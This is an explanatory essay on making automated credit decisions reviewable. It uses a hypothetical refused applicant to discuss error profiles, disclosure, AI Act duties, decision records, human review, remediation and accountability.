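In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose an approach they call reviewability. An organisation designs the whole process so that somebody can examine it later, from commissioning the system to investigating complaints about it. Record-keeping starts at commissioning, when the organisation records what the system is for, why it wants the system, which risks it foresees and what the supplier has promised.

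Ana's lender has to choose between its formula and a provider's black box. It asks experienced officers to reassess 1,000 past applications in depth and treats their conclusions as the right answers. The formula matches the officers' conclusions on 886 applications and the black box on 889. The black box gets only three more right, and nobody at the lender could check it by hand, so the lender keeps its formula. If the black box got 50 more right, the lender might accept it and add safeguards. Either way, the lender should file the figures, as Rudin's weaker rule would require, so that a supervisor can question the choice.

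The AI Act will require a related document from December 2027. Under Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a lender must assess a high-risk credit-scoring system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The lender must describe whom the system may affect, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it and how complaints will be handled. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't have to consider whether a simpler model would do. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the article's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards".

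### Who may keep what secret

The lender next decides what to tell each audience. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO) and its national AI institute (The Alan Turing Institute), lists six kinds of explanation to choose from, covering the reasons for a decision, the data behind it, who is responsible, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. Ana mainly needs the data and the name of someone who can review the decision.

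Providers and deployers usually justify telling people less by saying that disclosure would let people game the system or would reveal trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators should accept neither reason at face value. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for another person has different interests and can hide what they do. They treat the public as the principal and decision-makers as its agents, though private companies are agents only for certain purposes, such as obeying laws against discrimination. The argument applies even if a lender acts for its shareholders, because it requires only that the lender has duties to the public and that outsiders can't see whether it performs them.

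A lender can design its system to serve its own interests. Defaults cost it money, while applicants bear most of the harm from wrongful refusals, so it has little reason to pay for a system that makes fewer of them. It can cite the risk of gaming or the need to protect trade secrets to avoid showing anyone the system. Cofone and Strandburg add that a designer may choose an opaque model for a task that a transparent one could do nearly as well.

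Their remedy starts with an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake, overall and for each group. They would require one for every socially important decision. The 1,000 reassessed applications give this profile for the formula, where newcomers are people who have spent less than three years at their address:

| | Settled applicants | Newcomers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
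| Would repay, but the lender refused them | 35 of 700 (5%) | 51 of 170 (30%) | 86 of 870 (10%) |
| Would not repay, but the lender approved them | 25 of 100 (25%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 28 of 130 (22%) |
| All mistakes | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 54 of 200 (27%) | 114 of 1,000 (11.4%) |

The lender could truthfully advertise that it is right 88.6 percent of the time. But it wrongly refuses newcomers six times as often as settled applicants, and 25 of the 28 loans it should have refused go to settled applicants.

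For Cofone and Strandburg, a gap like this creates a presumption in favour of more disclosure. The lender can rebut it, for example by showing that it has little data on newcomers and that better data would cost too much. If it has no good justification, it has to reveal more, in stages, until an auditor can see the cause. Here the auditor would probably look first at the 5 points for each year at an address, then at the loans used to set that number.

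A gap in error rates doesn't prove that anyone acted selfishly. Cobbe and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, in which the critics and the developer used definitions of fairness that no system could satisfy together. If one group repays less often than another, a score that indicates the same chance of repayment in both groups will usually still produce different error rates. This is a weak excuse for Ana's lender, because its two groups would repay at similar rates, 85 percent for newcomers and 87.5 percent for settled applicants.

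A more serious difficulty is that a lender can't observe its wrongful refusals directly. Cofone and Strandburg accept approximate figures, for example from an intensive review of a sample. They also point out that anyone can count approvals by group without knowing which were right, and argue that a decision-maker with no error profile has failed a minimum standard. Reviewing a sample is reasonable, but officers who reassess old applications may share the formula's bias against newcomers. The lender would get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though some of them would default.

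### Gaming and trade secrets

According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosing an input creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions:

1. The input is a loose stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.
2. Applicants can change it.
3. The change costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change raises their score without making them more deserving or correcting a mistake.

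Ana can't add 14 years to her time at her address. She could become a safer borrower by paying off a loan, or correct an error by proving that she has already repaid one. But an applicant who moves a debt into a partner's name for a week before applying could also meet all four conditions. The lender can still tell people that debt counts, and keep such transfers from working by looking at a year of credit history. It could describe its checks for them only to an auditor.

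The error profile also helps test whether the lender's objection to disclosure is sincere. Gaming leads to more loans to people who won't repay. This lender already approves a quarter of the settled applicants who won't repay, so it would be odd for the lender to resist disclosure by claiming it can't tolerate such mistakes.

Trade secrecy benefits the public only if developers couldn't otherwise recover what they invest. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument for secrecy weak for systems that a government builds itself, or commissions under a contract that already pays for development. The argument is strongest for an accurate commercial model. An inaccurate one probably contains little worth protecting, and rivals who saw its details might improve on it. Even owners of accurate models can usually disclose where their data came from, whom the data represent and how they tested the models.

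They also say that an error profile poses no legitimate threat to trade secrets. A rival could learn from the table that this lender turns away many newcomers who would repay, but it would use that knowledge to lend to them, which is not a good reason to keep the table secret.

Disclosure to one audience need not mean disclosure to all of them. Ana's lender might divide the information like this:

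| Audience | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | the figures used, with their source and date; the main reasons; a change that would have been enough; a named contact | correct the figures or contest the refusal |
| Loan officer | the same, with the full credit file and the system's known weaknesses | overrule the score |
| Auditor or supervisor | the formula, training data, test results and decision records, in confidence | reproduce decisions and find patterns |
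| The public | the system's purpose and data sources, and approvals and errors by group | question the lender's policy |

Confidential audits bring back part of the original problem, because an auditor who depends on the lender's fees has a reason to please the lender. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge this and advise considering who funds the audits.

### Testing explanations on real cases

Before the lender sends any explanations, it should check whether they are true. It can take 200 past refusals, make the change each notice describes as sufficient, and rerun the applications. With the formula, all of them should pass. Any failure means the notice would have misled an applicant.

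An accurate notice can still be useless, so the lender also needs to test it on people. It could ask 20 recent applicants to read the notice, then say which figure they would check and whom they would contact. To test its officers, it could add ten files with wrong debt figures to their normal queue. Suppose officers find two of the ten errors when they see the score and its explanation first, and seven when they first work out the debts from bank statements. The lender would then do better to change the order of the screens than to buy a more sophisticated explanation.

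The AI Act doesn't require tests like these. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out what a provider must tell a deployer, including the system's accuracy and known risks. The provider must describe the system's ability to supply information that explains its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". A lender that wants either description should ask for it in the contract.

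### Evidence in somebody else's hands

A credit bureau supplies the data on Ana's debts, and a software company runs the program that imports it. The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence, as Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that connects its own software to an AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but the log may omit the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds and any processing of the output. Suppliers also update their models, so a system the lender tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

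If the lender had used a hosted language model, for example, it might still have Ana's letter and the recommendation to refuse her, but be unable to find out which version of the model produced the recommendation or what instructions the model was given. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property rights protected it.

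The AI Act closes only part of this gap. Under Article 26, deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 25 requires a written agreement on information and technical access between a provider and the companies that supply its components. This agreement is meant to help the provider comply with the Act, and the lender isn't a party to it.

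The lender therefore has to negotiate terms of its own. Useful ones would include:

- notice before the supplier changes the model or its settings, and a dated list of all changes
- a log for each decision, which the lender can retrieve without the supplier's help
- a deadline, such as five working days, for answering questions about a disputed decision
- access for the lender's auditors and its supervisor
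- access to old records after the contract ends

A small lender may not be able to get these terms from a large AI company, but it can still store the prompts, documents and thresholds it controls. If the supplier withdraws the model, though, nobody outside the supplier can rerun Ana's application on it, however much the lender has logged. This is a good reason to prefer a model the lender can keep for decisions people are likely to contest.

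### What Ana's record contains

Organisations often write down how a process should work and assume that it works that way. Cobbe and colleagues think records should show what actually happened each time, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. The lender kept these records of Ana's refusal:

| Record | What it later made possible |
|---|---|
| The credit file as it arrived from the bureau on 3 March | showed that the bureau had marked the loan as repaid |
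| The figures that went into the formula | showed that the lender had used 25 percent for her debt payments |
| The formula's version, output and threshold | let the reviewer reproduce the 380 and calculate a corrected score |
| Dated changes to the import software | showed when the fault began |
| The officer's actions, with times | showed that the officer confirmed the refusal in 90 seconds without opening the credit file |
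| The notice sent to Ana | showed what she knew when she challenged the decision |

If the lender had kept only the figures that went into the formula, it would probably have blamed the bureau. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies.

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but this doesn't guarantee a record like Ana's. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must include the input behind each match and the people who verified it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are insufficient because many serious failures come from unclear roles, careless delegation and weak oversight. The officer's 90 seconds are evidence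 of that kind of failure, and an ordinary system log wouldn't record them.

Recording everything would create other problems. Ana's record contains details of her debts, which somebody could steal or misuse. A reviewer who has to search thousands of entries may also miss the one that matters, and an organisation can exploit this by deliberately handing over too many documents. Cobbe and colleagues suggest keeping information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will need it. These criteria leave a lot to judgement, and sometimes the lender will find out only after a complaint what it should have kept.

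It also has to decide how long to keep the records. If it deleted them after six months, an applicant who discovered an error in the seventh month could have nothing left to check. Financial institutions have to keep these logs with their other regulatory documents, so financial law may require a longer period.

### The review

Ana's notice states that the lender used 25 percent for her debt payments. On 20 March she sends a letter from her bank confirming that she repaid one of the loans in November. A reviewer who didn't make the original decision has 45 minutes for the case and can approve the loan without a manager's permission.

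The reviewer opens the original credit file and sees that the bureau was right. The lender's import software had misread the bureau's code for a repaid loan as the code for an active one, which added 525 euros a month to Ana's debts. With the correct figure of 7 percent, her score is 452. The reviewer approves the loan on 27 March.

Neither Ana nor the reviewer had to understand the formula. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this approach from English administrative law, the law on how public bodies make decisions. Under that law, an official must consider the relevant facts, ignore irrelevant ones and get the facts right. A reviewer can check much of this without looking inside a model. Judges generally don't ask whether a decision was the best one, and public bodies have no general duty to give reasons.

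The approach works well when a figure is wrong. It would help Ana less if she accepted the figure but objected that 4 points per percent was too harsh, because the reviewer could confirm that the lender had followed its procedure and leave the refusal in place. The lender therefore needs to pass such complaints to someone who can change the formula, and that person has to answer them.

### Does a human reviewer change anything?

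Experiments in which people missed mistakes in AI advice give reason to doubt that human review will reliably catch errors, and so does experience in Poland. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, citing lack of time and fear of their supervisors among the reasons.

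Staff should rarely overrule a system that is rarely wrong, so a low rate of changes doesn't prove that their review is careless. But in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what such policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can even cause harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

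Other evidence is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in the United States in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault had made the hotline's software show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the families. Ana's loan officer would have similar information about her only after opening the credit file.

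People who know their own circumstances can find errors too. The US Federal Trade Commission reported a study to Congress in 2012 in which 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might have mattered, about a fifth got at least one report changed after disputing an error, and about 13 percent saw their credit score change. The study measured corrections to data, not to loan decisions, but Ana's lender needs applicants to find errors of this kind.

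The AI Act takes some account of these weaknesses. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override their output. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act doesn't mention time. Awareness of a bias may also do little to reduce it. An IAPP article on deployers' evidence says that an organisation chart doesn't prove that oversight exists. It lists as acceptable evidence a named reviewer with stated powers, a rule for when to intervene, a route for passing problems upwards and a record of what happened.

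British law distinguishes the officer who takes part in a decision from the person who reconsiders it. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the first role human involvement and the second human intervention. As under the GDPR, the special safeguards cover only solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* treats a decision without meaningful human involvement as solely automated, which should prevent a lender from denying applicants these safeguards by employing someone just to glance at each refusal. But the regulator's draft impact assessment, published in May (ICO, 2026), refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

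The planted errors from the testing stage are a more direct check than any definition. The lender can keep adding a few to the queue and measure how many its officers and reviewers catch. Those who catch almost none may need more time or better evidence, or the lender may need to admit that it is making automated decisions.

### The other 240 applicants

If the lender corrected only Ana's file, everyone else affected by the same error would have to discover it on their own. The record of software changes shows that an update on 15 January introduced the fault. The lender fixes it on 2 April and checks every application from that period. It finds 240 in which the software counted a repaid loan as active.

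The lender had approved 150 of these applicants despite the mistake. If it sets interest rates by score, some of them are paying too much, and it should refund them. Of the 90 it had refused, 38 pass with the correct figures, and the lender offers them loans. The other 52 still fall short, but the lender tells them about the mistake, because they may have planned their finances around a wrong number or may want to challenge another part of the decision.

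The search depends on the stored credit files. Without them, the lender would know that its software had been misreading a code, but not whose files contained it. The lender would have to ask the bureau for the old files again, or write to every applicant since January.

The 150 approved loans could also damage a future model. In the data, these borrowers appear to have heavy debts, but most will repay because their actual debts are lighter. A new model trained on the uncorrected data would give debt too little weight and approve some people who can't afford their loans.

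Upheld complaints need similar care. They reveal faults that the lender should fix, but they come only from people with the time and confidence to complain. Cofone and Strandburg point out that disadvantaged groups often have fewer resources for seeking redress. If the lender adjusted its formula only in response to complaints, its decisions would gradually improve mainly for the kinds of people who complain. It can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of refusals each month, including some from newcomers who never complained.

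### Someone who has to answer

So far the lender has relied on its staff to follow up on what they find. When several departments and suppliers each control part of a system, each can assume that another will act. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes this in clinical AI as an "accountability vacuum", in which laws may apply but nobody has clearly taken responsibility for monitoring and correcting the system. The paper proposes assigning responsibilities for each stage of a system's life, including investigating incidents and telling patients how to seek redress.

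Bank supervisors have long asked for something similar. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because of a faulty model. It called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed, independent people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. They need incentives and influence as well as competence. Since 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has also expected a bank to make a senior manager responsible for model risk if it uses its own models to set its capital requirements.

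At Ana's lender, the head of consumer lending owns the scoring system. She receives the error profile and the number of upheld complaints each quarter, and she can suspend the system. The board asks why officers were confirming refusals in 90 seconds. Part of her bonus depends on how many planted errors the officers catch. She could make those errors easier to spot, so the lender's auditors choose them.

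An internal owner still works for the lender. The board can act as a forum in Bovens's sense, but Ana has no influence over it. If the lender rejects her evidence or ignores her letter, the decision record will help her only if an ombudsman or a court can obtain it.

### What the frameworks ask for

Besides the AI Act, a lender might follow other frameworks, such as NIST's voluntary one. It asks organisations to set up ways for affected people to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use this feedback when evaluating the system.

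| Framework | Status | Records | Human review | Complaints from applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | binding, with most high-risk duties delayed | automatic logs, kept at least six months | competent overseers who can override the system | the lender must describe its complaint arrangements in advance |
| ICO and Turing guidance | voluntary, under review | documents on the system and its explanations | training for staff who use the system | a contact for human review |
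| NIST framework | voluntary | documented roles, tests and risks | defined oversight roles | appeals that feed into evaluation |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | supervisory guidance for banks | a list of models, with documents that newcomers to a model can follow | independent experts who can get a model changed | none |

The bank guidance is the strictest about independent challenge, but it gives refused applicants no role because it exists to protect banks from their models. NIST's framework links complaints most directly to evaluating a system, but no regulator enforces it. The British guidance is the most useful for writing Ana's notice. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute have had it under review since a new data law passed in June 2025. According to the blog Inside Privacy, the ICO says the law replaces a general ban on automated decisions, which had exceptions, with a right to challenge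 them.

The AI Act has the strongest legal force, but it partly relies on rules that banks already follow. A financial institution that complies with financial law on internal governance automatically meets the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but how effective the monitoring is then depends largely on whether financial supervisors look for wrongful refusals as well as bad loans.

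### Delay, expense and ritual

If the lender refuses 10,000 people a year and spends 45 minutes reviewing each case, it needs 7,500 hours, or more than four full-time employees. If it reviews only the refusals that people contest, and 5 percent do, it needs 375 hours. Most lenders can afford this, but it relies on applicants noticing errors, so it works only if the notices show them the figures. Reviewing a random sample of 50 refusals each month would add 450 hours a year.

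Review also takes time that some applicants don't have. Ana waited a week for her answer, which would be too long for someone who needed a loan to keep their flat. The lender could handle simple data errors within a day and reserve the longer process for disputes about the formula. In medicine, a doctor may have to act first and review the case later.

The requirements fall most heavily on small organisations, which can't spread the cost over many decisions. Some may buy a standard package of documents from a consultant and never look at it again. The accounting scholar Michael Power described this pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that organisations under audit learn to produce whatever auditors can check, whether or not their work improves. An impact assessment can become a ritual in the same way. For example, a lender might tick the box for "human oversight" merely because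 an officer clicks a button.

Rather than require another form, a supervisor could test whether a lender's process works. It could pick a few refusals at random, ask the lender to reproduce the decisions within a week, and ask what the lender had changed after its last ten upheld complaints. A lender with a working process could answer from its records in an afternoon, while one that had only bought the documents would struggle, however complete they were.
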